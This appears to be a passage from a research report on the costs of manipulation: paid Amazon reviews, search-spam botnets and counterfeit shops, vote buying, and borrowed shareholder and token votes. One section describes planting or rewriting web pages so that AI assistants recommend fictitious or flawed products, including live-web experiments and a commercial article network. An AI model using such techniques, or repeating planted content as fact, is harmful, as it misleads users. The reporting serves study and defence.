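Oak and Shafiq surveyed 38 agents and 36 reviewers, whom the agents call "jennies". The agents lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and worked in teams of 10 to 200 for sellers in China. Their other income averaged about $100 a month, so two dozen reviews could double it. The reviewers were mostly well-educated Americans and Canadians who liked getting free things. One resold the products at about 75% of the price and had made over $300 in the previous month.

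None of them can complain to Amazon if a deal goes wrong, and the survey turned up three common frauds:

- **Reviewers cheat sellers.** The reviewer collects the refund and then returns the product to Amazon for a second one. Fifteen agents had come across this. If one reviewer in twenty did it with a $25 product, it would add about $1.25 to the cost of each review.
- **Agents cheat reviewers.** The agent gives the seller their own PayPal details and keeps the refund. Seventeen reviewers knew of cases. Some victims take revenge with a bad review, so the seller loses as well.
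- **Sellers cheat reviewers to hurt a rival.** A seller poses as a competitor, recruits reviewers for the competitor's product and never refunds them. The reviewers return the product and leave angry one-star reviews. Four reviewers and five agents said they had experienced this.

The last of these undermines an argument by Sherry He and colleagues, who expect few sellers to buy negative reviews of rivals because the attacker would have to refund the full price of someone else's product and get nothing back from Amazon. For a $25 product, that comes to $27.37 per review. But an attacker who never intends to pay the refund shifts nearly all of this cost to the deceived reviewer. Oak and Shafiq's sample is too small to show how common the trick is.

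Honest sellers also suffer as a side effect. Eleven reviewers said they gave bad reviews to products they had bought normally, even good ones, so that their profiles wouldn't contain only five-star reviews.

### How fake reviews change what people choose

Sales records can't show whether fake reviews led shoppers to choose worse products. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an experiment with 10,000 people in the UK. Each participant visited an imitation of Amazon, chose one of five products of the same type (headphones, dashcams or cordless vacuum cleaners), all at the same price, and had a chance of receiving it for free. The consumer group Which? had rated one of the five a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the rest mediocre, but participants didn't see these ratings.

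With honest reviews, about one person in ten chose the worst product, the Don't Buy. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about six more, so the two together roughly doubled demand for it.

One group saw clumsy fakes, including some in which the reviewer admitted to being paid, and these had much the same effect as the better-written ones. Frequent online shoppers were more easily misled than others. A warning at the top of the page, with tips for spotting fakes, cut the share of participants who chose the worst product by 23%.

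Akesson and colleagues put the harm at about 12 cents for each dollar spent. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimate a much smaller harm for Amazon as a whole, about 24 cents per purchase, or 1% of the median price. The two studies examined different conditions. In Akesson's experiment, everyone in the treatment groups saw a heavily promoted bad product among only five choices, at fixed prices. Gandhi and colleagues modelled a market in which many products come from honest sellers, who cut their prices to compete, and shoppers already distrust ratings somewhat.

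Their model also suggests why Amazon might not try harder to remove fake reviews. Amazon takes a share of the sales that fake reviews bring in, so it would lose a little revenue by removing them all. It would lose more if it removed them without shoppers knowing, because shoppers would go on distrusting ratings that had become accurate.

### Deals the researchers couldn't see

Sherry He and colleagues could see that a seller was asking for reviews and that reviews then appeared, but they couldn't tell which ones the seller had paid for. They also saw the commissions that sellers offered, but not what sellers actually paid. Any figure for the number of bought reviews per product or the cost of a campaign is therefore an estimate.

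The researchers only watched Facebook groups that anyone could find by searching. Almost none of the sellers there were well-known brands, which might mean that such brands don't buy reviews or that they use more private channels. Sellers of some of the competing products used for comparison had probably bought reviews elsewhere, which would make the differences between the two groups look smaller than they are. Campaigns also seem to have started up to two weeks before the first post the researchers found, so their estimate may miss part of the early rise in sales.

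### What fines add to the cost

None of these calculations includes an expected penalty. In October 2024, a rule took effect from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The rule bans buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Courts can fine businesses that knowingly break it. The maximum fine was $53,088 per violation in 2025 and rises with inflation.

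If one bought review in 5,000 led to the full fine, the expected penalty would be $10.62 per review, more than half of the $19.37 that a review otherwise costs. So even a very small risk would matter if the commission could collect. Sherry He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products had sellers in China. The 2021 draft of *The Market for Fake Reviews* concluded that finding and punishing so many foreign sellers was probably impractical.

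Sellers can also end up paying only a small part of a large penalty. The commission's first case over paid reviews on Amazon, against a seller of weight-loss supplements in 2019, ended in a $12.8 million judgment that was to be suspended once the seller paid $50,000. Under the new rule, the commission sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025.

UK law puts more pressure on the websites. Since April 2025 it has been illegal to write or commission fake reviews, and sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In June 2025 Amazon promised the authority that it would improve its detection of fake reviews and penalise sellers who inflate their ratings.

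Regulators can find Amazon much more easily than a small exporter in Shenzhen. A fine on Amazon wouldn't directly raise the seller's costs, but faster deletion of bought reviews would. If Amazon removed half of them before shoppers saw them, each surviving review would cost $38.73 instead of $19.37, and the seller in the example would need nearly five extra sales to break even.

### What AI-written reviews make cheaper

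Language models can now write product reviews that people can't tell from real ones. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), Weiyao Meng, John Harvey and colleagues asked people to sort real reviews from machine-written ones. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and language models given the same task did no better.

Using AI to write reviews saves little for a seller who uses the refund scheme, because hardly any of the $19.37 pays for writing. The clearest price for the writing is the extra $5 that one reviewer surveyed by Oak and Shafiq was once offered for a review of more than 200 words. The reviewer was offered another $5 for a picture or video. Five others said they ignored the agents' advice on length because long, glowing reviews were too hard to make up. AI removes that difficulty and perhaps the $5 for length, but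 someone still has to buy the product, and the seller still has to pay the agent, the fees and the cost of making it.

The saving is much larger on sites that accept reviews from people who haven't bought anything. On those sites the seller needs only an account, which can cost a few cents, and some text, which is now almost free. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without reliable proof of purchase are open to automated fraud. On Amazon, better writing may still help a fake review get past the filters, but the experiment by Akesson and colleagues suggests that it would do little more to persuade shoppers, because clumsy fakes also fooled them.

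## Search rankings: studies of spam and staged tests

Two months after sellers bought Amazon reviews, the only gain they still had was a better position in the site's search results. On the wider web, people pay for search position directly. Websites at the top of Google's results attract far more visitors than those further down, and they don't pay for the clicks, so a high rank can be worth a lot to a shop or a scammer. The trade in higher ranks, known as search engine optimisation, was a $76 billion business in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). That total includes honest work such as clearer titles and faster pages, so it doesn't measure what manipulation costs.

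### What raises a page's rank

A search engine runs a crawler, a program that reads web pages and stores copies of them. When somebody searches, the engine finds pages whose text matches the query and puts them in order, partly by the links that other pages make to them. In the original version of PageRank, the formula behind Google's early success, every page had a score:

**score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (for each page that links here, its score ÷ its number of links, added up)**

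Suppose a newspaper's page has a score of 50 and contains 20 links, one of them to a bakery. That link adds 0.85 × 50 ÷ 20, or about 2.1 points, to the bakery's score. Suppose the baker then sets up 100 junk pages that link only to the bakery. Nobody links to the junk pages, so each scores 0.15, but together they add 12.75 points, six times as much as the newspaper's link. Google has since added many other signals and tries to ignore links like these, so spammers look for links that seem genuine.

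Spammers can pay website owners to insert links, or build a network of sites that link to one another. They can also buy an expired domain, a web address its owner has given up, because other sites may still link to it. Spammers who hack somebody else's site benefit from its reputation without paying for it.

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) reports that a new domain cost only a few dollars in 2014. Like a ten-cent fake account, a domain achieves nothing on its own. Asking prices for links are harder to interpret than those for followers. Buyers can count followers, but they can't see whether a search engine gives a link any weight, and if the rank rises, something else may have caused it.

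### Inside a network of hacked websites

Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013), in *Juice*, studied a spammer's botnet, in this case a group of hacked websites under one operator's control. After about 40 attempts, they found a site owner willing to send them the code the hacker had installed. The code let them find other sites in the network and read the operator's instructions for nine months.

The code showed each kind of visitor something different. Google's crawler received text and pictures about whatever people were searching for at the time, plus links to other hacked sites. People who clicked on a Google result were sent to a scam site. The hacked site's owner saw the normal page, so had little reason to suspect anything. The researchers warned nearly 70 owners, but only seven removed the code.

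The operator concentrated the links on a few sites. In the first part of the study, 12 sites received hundreds of links a day from the rest of the network, while 532 received fewer than ten. A few top positions bring in more visitors than many low ones, and concentrating the links also exposed fewer sites to detection.

During a burst of activity in April 2011, the researchers repeated searches in which they had found the botnet's pages. Within 24 hours, the number of these spam results rose from 374 to 1,089. Google's warnings took more than 48 hours to begin catching up. On the busiest day, this one botnet produced 69% of all the spam results of this type that the researchers found.

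Most of the visitors were sent to fake antivirus programs, which pretend to find a virus and charge for removing it. In June 2011 the FBI took action against that business, and from July hardly any of the hacked sites sent visitors to scams. The operator tried pirated software, pay-per-click adverts and other schemes, but never returned to the earlier level of activity.

This suggests that cutting off the income had an effect that Google's warnings did not. However, the number of working spam results had already fallen substantially by the end of April, as Google labelled them and owners cleaned their sites. The FBI's action therefore better explains why no new burst followed than why the first one ended. The evidence also comes from a single operator.

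Hacking sites also made each visit much cheaper. In *deSEO* (2011), John, Yu and colleagues examined another attack, which used more than 5,000 hacked domains and drew over 81,000 visits, or about 16 per domain. Buying that many domains at $10 each would have cost the attacker about 62 cents per visit, and new domains would probably have ranked much lower.

### What demotion and seizure did to sales

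*Search + Seizure* studied spam that advertised counterfeit luxury goods. From November 2013 to July 2014, Wang, Der and colleagues checked the top 100 Google results every day for 1,600 searches such as "cheap louis vuitton". They found 2.7 million spam results leading to 7,484 shops, and traced more than half of the results to 52 campaigns.

They estimated sales from order numbers, which these shops assigned consecutively. If a test order received number 5,210 one Monday and another received 5,351 the next, other people had placed about 140 orders in between. The method overstates sales, because shops assigned the number before taking payment and some customers backed out.

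The payoff could be large. A copy of a $2,400 handbag might sell for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make, leaving a margin of $230. One counterfeit Chanel shop had 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, and about one in 151 led to an order. If every order had been for a handbag with that margin, the shop would have made about $142,000, or $1.52 per visit. That is an upper limit, before shipping, payment fees and the cost of the spam.

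The study compared three defences:

- **Demotion.** The spam results of one of the biggest campaigns dropped sharply in December 2013, and its shops' orders fell soon afterwards. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages, its warnings had put shoppers off, or the operators had stopped working on them. Another campaign had almost nothing in the top ten for most of March 2014 but hundreds of results in the top 100, and its orders stayed high.
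- **Warning labels.** Google marked only 2.5% of the spam results as hacked. Where the researchers could measure the delay, the label took between 13 and 32 days to appear on average.
- **Seizing domains.** Brands went to court to take over shops' web addresses, but they reached only 3.9% of the shops, typically after about two months. Of the 290 shops that lost their addresses, 187 moved to new ones.

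When one Abercrombie shop's domain was seized, its orders fell immediately, even though its spam pages were pointing to a new address within 24 hours. Three other shops in the same campaign carried on as before.

The loss from a seizure is roughly:

**seller's loss = price of a new domain + days offline × daily profit**

At the upper limit above, the Chanel shop made about $2,300 a day. A week offline would have cost it about $16,000, far more than the few dollars for a domain. But the shop had already moved to a second address when a brand seized the first in July 2014, so it lost no time. The brand's legal process could cost 50 to 100 times as much as a domain.

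Counting demoted pages or seized domains can therefore mislead people about how well a defence works. A drop from fifth place to fifteenth looks like a success but may barely affect orders. Action against a scam's income can reduce spam without changing search rankings. Wang, Der and colleagues also noticed that their purchases from 12 campaigns went through only three banks. Cutting off those banks might have hurt many sellers at once, though the researchers didn't test this.

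### A year of product reviews

Many search spam pages make money from affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, measured how common such pages were by repeatedly running 7,392 searches for phrases such as "best headphones" between August 2022 and September 2023. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages only by their text.

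| | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classified as reviews | Spam sites among the most common sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in a large sample of the web had affiliate links, so all four engines returned such pages far more often than chance would. This is expected because people were searching for reviews, and affiliate links are a common way to fund them. Part of the gap between Google and ChatNoir is due to ChatNoir finding fewer reviews. Dividing the first column by the second gives 0.54 for Google, 0.46 for ChatNoir and 0.71 for Bing. By this rough measure, Google did only slightly worse than ChatNoir, which nobody tries to manipulate, while Bing did much worse.

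Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and used simpler, more repetitive language. This doesn't show that the links raised the rank, because sites that earn more per visitor can afford more optimisation, which would produce the same pattern.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking system during the year, and the study found that spam sites often vanished within two weeks of one. Affiliate pages then slowly recovered until the next change. A spammer who can earn back the cost of a site in a few weeks may not mind losing it. Bevendorff and colleagues found that several of the spam sites had probably been ordinary websites before someone bought or hijacked them.

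### Edited pages and AI answers

Many people now ask an AI assistant instead of looking through a list of links. The assistant searches the web, passes some of the pages to a language model and writes one answer, usually citing a few sources. Changing web content to influence these answers is called generative engine optimisation. A manipulator has to get a page into the assistant's search results and then get the model to base its answer on that page.

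Laboratory studies mostly test the second step. For *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote sellers' pages in 22 ways across 600 cases where an assistant had to recommend products. The most effective rewriting increased how often flawed products were recommended by 83.2 percentage points. In one case from *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), a program repeatedly edited a business's page and checked the answer, and the business went from unranked to first in the ninth round. It had dropped out of the ranking earlier, when the program repeated the same boast in too many places.

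These results leave out the cost of getting a page to rank in search results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) used an imitation search tool and published nothing on the web, which avoided harming anyone but did not test whether the planted pages would rank in a real search. The studies also differ in how much of a page they let the attacker change. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) points out that a method can therefore look better simply because its designers let it change more.

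Getting a page into search results may be fairly cheap, because a manipulator can post on a site that search engines already trust. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) found that 52.4% of the top-ranked pages in search results for product questions were user-generated content, such as forum posts, compared with 18.7% of pages ranked fourth to tenth.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 topics with little reliable information available, published one page about each on the live web, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, and only 26.8% of the planted content that the assistants used or cited came with a warning.

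The success rate was 42.3% for pages on an established site or on a new site that the researchers had submitted to search engines by hand. Pages on new sites left for search engines to discover would have appeared in only about 8% of answers, assuming each level of visibility had about the same number of topics. Established domains are expensive, but submitting a new one takes little effort. The 42.3% combines the two, so it doesn't show how well submission works on its own.

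The experiment also assumed that somebody would ask about the planted topic. An invented supplement has no competition in the search results, but nobody will buy it until the manipulator persuades people to look it up. Guerra and colleagues deliberately left out the cost of persuading them.

### Twenty minutes and a hot dog contest

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then repeated the claim, he reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. This took less than 24 hours, and Anthropic's Claude reportedly wasn't fooled, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

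Twenty minutes is a good measure of the effort of writing the article, but it excludes building the website. The topic was also about as easy as possible to rank for. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that practically nobody searches for it. Someone trying to become the best-rated mortgage broker in London would have to compete with thousands of pages whose owners have money at stake.

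The evidence on how long the effect lasted is weak. On 24 February The Donut reported that the trick still worked on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A day later, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok describing the article as deliberately fake. By then, news stories about the hoax had filled the gap it exploited, so the effect might have lasted longer for a manipulator who kept quiet.

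### Buying AI recommendations in bulk

Companies already sell ways to manipulate what AI assistants recommend. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast in China showed a service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind within days. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, investigated a network of this kind. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, then searched for other accounts that behaved like the ones that published them. They found 1,985 accounts that had posted an estimated 466,357 promotional articles on three Chinese platforms.

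The accounts had almost no readers. On Bilibili, one of the platforms, the median account had nine followers. The articles only need to be found by a search engine, so nobody has to buy the bigger audience that selling directly to people would require. Many of the articles copy the wording of a shopper's question and then list the client first.

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine American and Chinese AI assistants the kinds of questions the articles were written to answer. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that named the relevant client raised the share to 20%, but that count includes independent coverage. In a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and leading brands 68% of the time.

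Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without the articles, so the 52% doesn't measure what the clients got for their money. Clients that published more articles were not named more often, though this comparison covered only 14 clients. In the first set, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page did so, and 15% otherwise. This is consistent with the articles working, but a well-known brand would also appear more often in both the pages and the answers. A better test would be to order articles for a random half of a group of obscure brands, then compare how often the assistants name the brands in each half.

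Existing information offered some protection. One client, a firm selling stock tips, had a regulatory penalty on record. Although the network had published articles defending its clients, 19 of 25 answers about the firm's reliability mentioned the penalty.

Public exposure changed the format of the articles more than it reduced their number. Articles written as rankings fell from 50% of the promotional articles on Bilibili's main accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, as the network switched to other formats. The number of accounts posting each month did not fall after the broadcast. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking for coordinated accounts instead of suspicious wording, which is easier to change.

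### Why there is no reliable price per rank

The cost of a higher rank depends first on the query. In the counterfeit study, spam filled almost 40% of the top ten results for Moncler jackets at its peak, but never more than 0.4% for golf equipment. The network's clients appeared in at least 79% of AI assistants' answers in five product categories and at most 17% in four others.

Spending more also doesn't reliably improve a campaign's ranking. One counterfeit campaign kept its place in the results for Beats headphones with 95 spam domains, while competitors used 439 and 926. Seventeen campaigns competed in searches for Uggs boots, where only ten results fit on the first page. If every campaign doubled its links, their order might not change. The cost of a place depends on what rivals are spending, which no campaign can see.

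Search companies then change the rules, so a price measured before one of Google's eleven changes in 2022 and 2023 might have been wrong two weeks later. AI answers vary even without such a change. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a test in which four assistants given the same question shared very few sources. When Tang and colleagues asked one assistant the same question three times, the answers agreed on whether to name the client in only 71% of cases. A single successful test, like the hot dog article, can show that an attack is possible at a certain cost, but estimating the price of a result takes many attempts on the same query, on the same engine and at about the same time.

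## Bought votes: surveys, field experiments and market prices

Someone rigging an AI leaderboard can vote from their own accounts, but a party buying votes in an election has to rely on other people. Parties in much of the world buy votes, as *The Puzzling Practice of Paying "Cash for Votes"* (Murugesan and Tyran, 2023) shows in a review of the evidence. In theory, no rational party should, because the ballot is usually secret and a voter can take the money and vote for somebody else.

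### From a payment to a changed vote

Only some of the people a party pays vote differently as a result, so:

**price per changed vote = payment ÷ share of paid voters whose choice changes**

Candidates rarely hand out the money themselves. They use brokers, well-known local people who can guess which of their neighbours will keep a bargain. Brokers want wages, and some of them also keep money meant for voters:

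**price per changed vote = (payment + broker's wage per voter) ÷ (share of the money that reaches voters × share of paid voters whose choice changes)**

Suppose a party gives its brokers $5,000 to pay 1,000 voters $5 each, plus $1,000 in wages for themselves. The brokers keep a fifth of the voters' money, so only 800 people are paid. If one in eight of them changes their vote, the party has spent $6,000 on 100 votes, or $60 each, which is 12 times the payment to each voter.

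The effect of the $60 also varies. A voter who switches from the rival changes the winning margin by two votes, while one who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by one. But a party can see who turns up at the polling station, so it can more easily check that voters kept their side of the deal when it pays its own supporters to vote or the rival's supporters to stay away.

### Getting round the secret ballot

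Some buyers break the secrecy. Parties in the Philippines have reportedly given voters carbon paper to copy their ballots, or lent them phones to photograph them. In Uganda, 28% of the brokers interviewed by Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues (2024), in *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely*, said they had cast ballots for voters who pretended to be illiterate. In São Tomé and Príncipe, a small West African country, such tricks seem to have been less common. Only 14% of people who knew somebody with an offer mentioned any, according to Vicente (2007), in *Is Vote Buying Effective?*

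Gratitude probably matters more. A study in Paraguay by Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter used an experimental game to measure how strongly people return favours. People who scored one standard deviation higher, a moderately large difference, were 44% more likely to get an offer for their vote, so the brokers could apparently tell who would feel obliged.

An offer may also make people doubt that their vote is secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election. When the story included a gift from a rival candidate's broker, the share who thought the broker had no chance of finding out how they voted fell from 40.5% to 34%. The change is small, and the election was hypothetical. In a laboratory election, though, people who received a bribe were more doubtful of secrecy and more likely to vote for the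 briber. If real voters react the same way, a party that offers bribes gets some of the benefit of monitoring votes without paying to monitor them.

### Experiments on campaigns against vote buying

Comparing paid voters with unpaid ones reveals little about what the money achieved, because brokers choose people who are likely to comply. Researchers can hardly buy votes at random in a real election, so they have randomised campaigns against vote buying instead. They reason that if money changes votes, weakening its influence should change them too.

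Vicente tested a campaign against vote buying before São Tomé's presidential election of July 2006. Interviewers visited 50 areas and, in 40 chosen at random, handed out leaflets from the electoral commission saying that vote buying was illegal. They also told people that whether they accepted a gift mattered less than whether they let it influence their vote. The study followed 1,034 people from before the election until after it.

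People who had seen vote buying in their neighbourhood reported a median price of $4.20 (about 50,000 dobras). They reported $7.10 (about 90,000 dobras) for the more important parliamentary election that March. Average income was about $100 a month.

In areas that received leaflets, people thought money decided fewer votes, and more of them switched to the incumbent president during the campaign. In the official results, the incumbent's lead over the challenger was also six or seven percentage points larger in those areas, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Vicente's explanation is that the challenger had entered the race late and was still buying votes when the leaflets arrived. The published version, *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (Vicente 2014), also reports lower turnout, by 3–6% according to IGC's *Is vote-buying always bad for development?*, so some of the money had been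 paying people to turn out.

These results allow a very rough estimate of the price per changed vote. Suppose the challenger paid $4.20 to a third of all voters, an average of $1.40 per voter, and the leaflets cancelled the whole effect of the payments. A 6.5-point increase in the lead means about 3.25% of voters switched. The price per changed vote is then $1.40 ÷ 0.0325, or about $43, roughly ten times the payment. The one-third share is a guess based on the 38% of people who said someone close to them had received an offer. The leaflets probably cancelled only part of the effect, in which case the true price was lower.

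Payment size also seems to matter. *Measuring Vote-Selling* (Hicken, Leider and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the 2013 elections in Sorsogon City, the Philippines, candidates for mayor and vice-mayor typically paid 250 to 500 pesos ($5.57 to $11.14), while city council candidates paid 20 to 100 pesos ($0.45 to $2.23). Most candidates attached the cash to a sample ballot with their name on it, and some came back with more if a rival outbid them.

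Hicken, Leider and colleagues divided 883 voters into three groups, as they report in *Temptation in vote-selling* (2017), the main paper on the experiment. They invited one group to promise not to take money and another to promise to vote according to their conscience even if they took it. The third group made no promise.

The researchers couldn't see anyone's ballot, so they asked people to rate the candidates before the election and to say afterwards whom they had voted for. Anyone who said they voted for a candidate they hadn't rated among their favourites counted as a switcher. People switch for honest reasons too, but those should be equally common in all three groups.

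Among people who had made no promise, 47.1% switched in the council race. The promise to refuse money cut this by 10.9 percentage points, but it had almost no effect in the races for mayor and vice-mayor, where the payments were several times larger. The promise to take the money and vote by conscience worked less well, and it seems to have increased switching in the mayor and vice-mayor races. Hicken and colleagues suggest that this promise reassured some people who would otherwise have refused the money, and that they took it expecting it not to affect their vote but were swayed by it anyway.

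If 60 pesos from a single candidate had changed 10.9% of council votes, each changed vote would have cost 550 pesos, or about $12. The total cost could be higher, because voters could choose up to four councillors and several candidates were paying them. But the promise surely didn't prevent every sale, so the money may have changed more than 10.9% of votes, which would lower the cost per vote.

The results also depend on people reporting their votes truthfully. Someone who had promised not to sell might have been too embarrassed to admit switching their vote. Hicken and colleagues argue that such embarrassment would have affected answers about the mayor at least as much as answers about the council, and they found the opposite.

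The Ugandan experiment was much larger. Before the 2016 general election, activists took leaflets to 1,427 villages, held meetings and asked each village to pass a resolution against selling votes. Many villages preferred a softer slogan, "eat widely, vote wisely", meaning that people should take everyone's money and vote as they liked. Blattman and colleagues interviewed 28,454 voters afterwards.

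The campaign did not reduce vote buying. Incumbents bought as many votes as before, and challengers bought more, apparently because they saw a chance to compete in villages that incumbents had dominated. In parishes where the campaign reached every voter, the vote share was about 3.2 percentage points lower for the president and about 4.2 points lower for sitting members of parliament. Some of these differences were due to the challengers' extra effort, so they don't measure how many votes the incumbents had gained from vote buying. By the 2021 election, the effect on the president's vote had disappeared.

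In villages without the campaign, 12% of people said they had taken cash from one candidate and voted for another. *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely?* (Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that about 40% of the whole sample admitted taking cash. So roughly three in ten of those who took money voted against someone who had paid them. At most, the money changed the votes of the other seven in ten, but the true share is probably far lower because most of the cash came from incumbents, who were popular anyway.

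The brokers working for incumbents had little reason to warn that payments were becoming less effective, since the candidate might have moved the money to another area. A party can therefore keep paying for votes it isn't getting, even when nobody steals the money.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether buying votes works. Murugesan and Tyran cite evidence that it is effective in Kenya, but also research on Benin and on 17 African elections that found little or no effect. Candidates may keep paying because their rivals do. Simon Chauchard found that candidates in a local election in Mumbai thought it risky to be the only one giving nothing. If every candidate pays and the payments cancel out, votes have a price even though the money changes hardly any votes.

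### How surveys get the price wrong

Murugesan and Tyran report that the average payment in Uganda in 2016 was a quarter of the monthly minimum wage. That was only 1,500 shillings, or about 45 cents at the 2016 exchange rate, because the minimum wage had been 6,000 shillings a month since 1984.

Even this isn't what a typical seller received, because the averages Blattman and colleagues give, 1,055 shillings from incumbents and 347 from challengers, seem to include everyone who received nothing. Since 28% of people reported cash from an incumbent and 15% from a challenger, those who were paid received on average about 3,800 shillings ($1.10) from incumbents and 2,300 shillings (70 cents) from challengers. An earlier study put the median price of a Ugandan vote in 2011 at five days' average income, which would be several dollars. Prices may have fallen, but such a large gap more likely comes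 from differences in the questions and the people surveyed.

The number of people selling votes is just as uncertain. In a 2009 survey in Brazil, 28% of voters said they had received an offer for their vote, and 65% knew of votes being exchanged for cash. In the World Values Survey, 76% of Brazilians reported vote buying. Asking about the neighbourhood can exaggerate the trade, because ten neighbours may all report the same payment. People asked about their own votes may not admit to selling them, since doing so is usually illegal and often embarrassing.

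A list experiment lets people answer without admitting anything. Researchers show one group three harmless statements, such as "I ate fast food every week", and ask how many are true, but not which. Another group, chosen at random, sees the same three plus "I accepted cash from a candidate". Then:

**share who took cash = average count in the group with four statements − average count in the group with three**

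If the averages are 1.9 and 1.6, about 30% took cash, and nobody knows who they were. In Turkey's 2011 election, this method suggested that parties had targeted more than a third of voters, twice the share who said so when asked directly. In the Philippines, Indonesia, Uruguay, Chile and Bolivia, direct questions gave similar results to this method, presumably because people there were less ashamed of it.

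The method is less precise because the answers to the harmless statements add noise. It also does not measure how much people received or whether the money changed their vote. Calculating a price per changed vote requires both, and no survey method directly measures whether the money changed a vote.

### Moldova: police figures and court findings

Moldova held a presidential election on 20 October 2024, along with a referendum on writing the aim of joining the European Union into the constitution. "Yes" won the referendum by about 10,500 votes out of roughly 1.5 million. That month, Moldova's police said that a network run from Moscow by Ilan Șor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman, had sent $39 million to more than 138,000 people in September and October.

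This would be about $283 per person, far more than the payments in São Tomé, Sorsogon or Uganda. The police figures don't show how many recipients changed their vote. If all the money was meant to buy votes, the price of each changed vote would depend on that share as follows:

| Share of recipients who changed their vote | Votes changed | Price per changed vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,900 | $5,650 |
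| 10% | 13,800 | $2,830 |
| 30% | 41,400 | $940 |
| 50% | 69,000 | $565 |

If about 5,300 more people had switched from "yes" to "no", the result would have been reversed. At $2,830 each, those votes would have cost about $15 million. But some of the $39 million may have paid for organisers and protesters, in which case each vote cost less than the figure in the table.

Courts have established less than the police allege. In August 2025 a court in Chișinău, the capital, sentenced Evghenia Guțul, the governor of the Gagauzia region, to seven years in prison for channelling illegal Russian money to Șor's party. Guțul denied the charges. The case concerned party funding between 2019 and 2022 and did not establish that anybody paid voters in 2024. The $283 is therefore an average of transfers that the police allege, not a proven price for a vote.

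A guilty plea in Philadelphia gives firmer figures for a case in which the buyer bribed a polling official instead of paying voters. In 2020 Domenick Demuro, who ran a polling station there, admitted taking bribes to add ballots for a political consultant's clients. He added 27 in the 2014 primary election, 40 in 2015 and 46 in 2016, for between $300 and $5,000 per election. Depending on which payment went with which election, each vote cost between about $6.50 and $185. Every added vote went to the intended candidates, so the price per vote was also the price per changed vote.

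### Why borrowed shareholder votes sold for nothing

Shareholders also vote, for example on who sits on a company's board, and anyone can openly acquire votes by borrowing shares. The votes go to whoever holds the shares on a particular day, the record date, so someone can borrow shares the day before, return them the day after, and vote at the meeting weeks later without owning any.

Susan Christoffersen, Christopher Geczy, David Musto and Adam Reed found in *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (2007) that borrowing of American shares rose on the record date, as it would if people wanted the votes. The borrowing fee did not rise, so on average the votes sold for nothing.

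The ordinary fee for borrowing shares is small. At 0.2% a year, borrowing a million $50 shares for one day costs about $274. The borrower also has to deposit slightly more than the value of the shares as security, say $51 million, and gets it back when the shares are returned.

The price stays low partly because a shareholder with a few thousand votes has almost no chance of deciding the result, and so loses almost nothing by giving them up. Christoffersen and colleagues also argue that a shareholder who doesn't know which side is right may gain by passing the votes to someone who does, provided both want the company to do well. Consistent with this argument, borrowing was more common at poorly performing companies and in close votes. Borrowing was also associated with more support for shareholders' proposals and more opposition to management's.

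A borrower who wants the company to do badly pays the same price as any other, and lenders don't ask what the votes are for. In 2002 Laxey Partners, a hedge fund with about 1% of the property company British Land, borrowed roughly 42 million more shares shortly before a meeting to vote for its own proposal to break up the company.

Borrowing a majority of votes may cost money even though the average price is zero. Reena Aggarwal, Pedro Saffi and Jason Sturgess found in 2015 that large investors recall lent shares before important votes, so fewer free votes are available when votes are most valuable.

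### Votes that come with tokens

Many cryptocurrency projects let the holders of a "governance token" vote on how to run the project, usually with one vote per token. Holders can sell or lend these votes, and some websites exist for the purpose.

In April 2025 a buyer on one such site, LobbyFi, paid 5 ether, just under $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in the Arbitrum project. The buyer used them to support a candidate for a paid seat on an oversight committee. The tokens behind the votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the votes cost 0.15% of the tokens' value. As with shares, the people who supplied the votes gave up very little, because most would not otherwise have voted.

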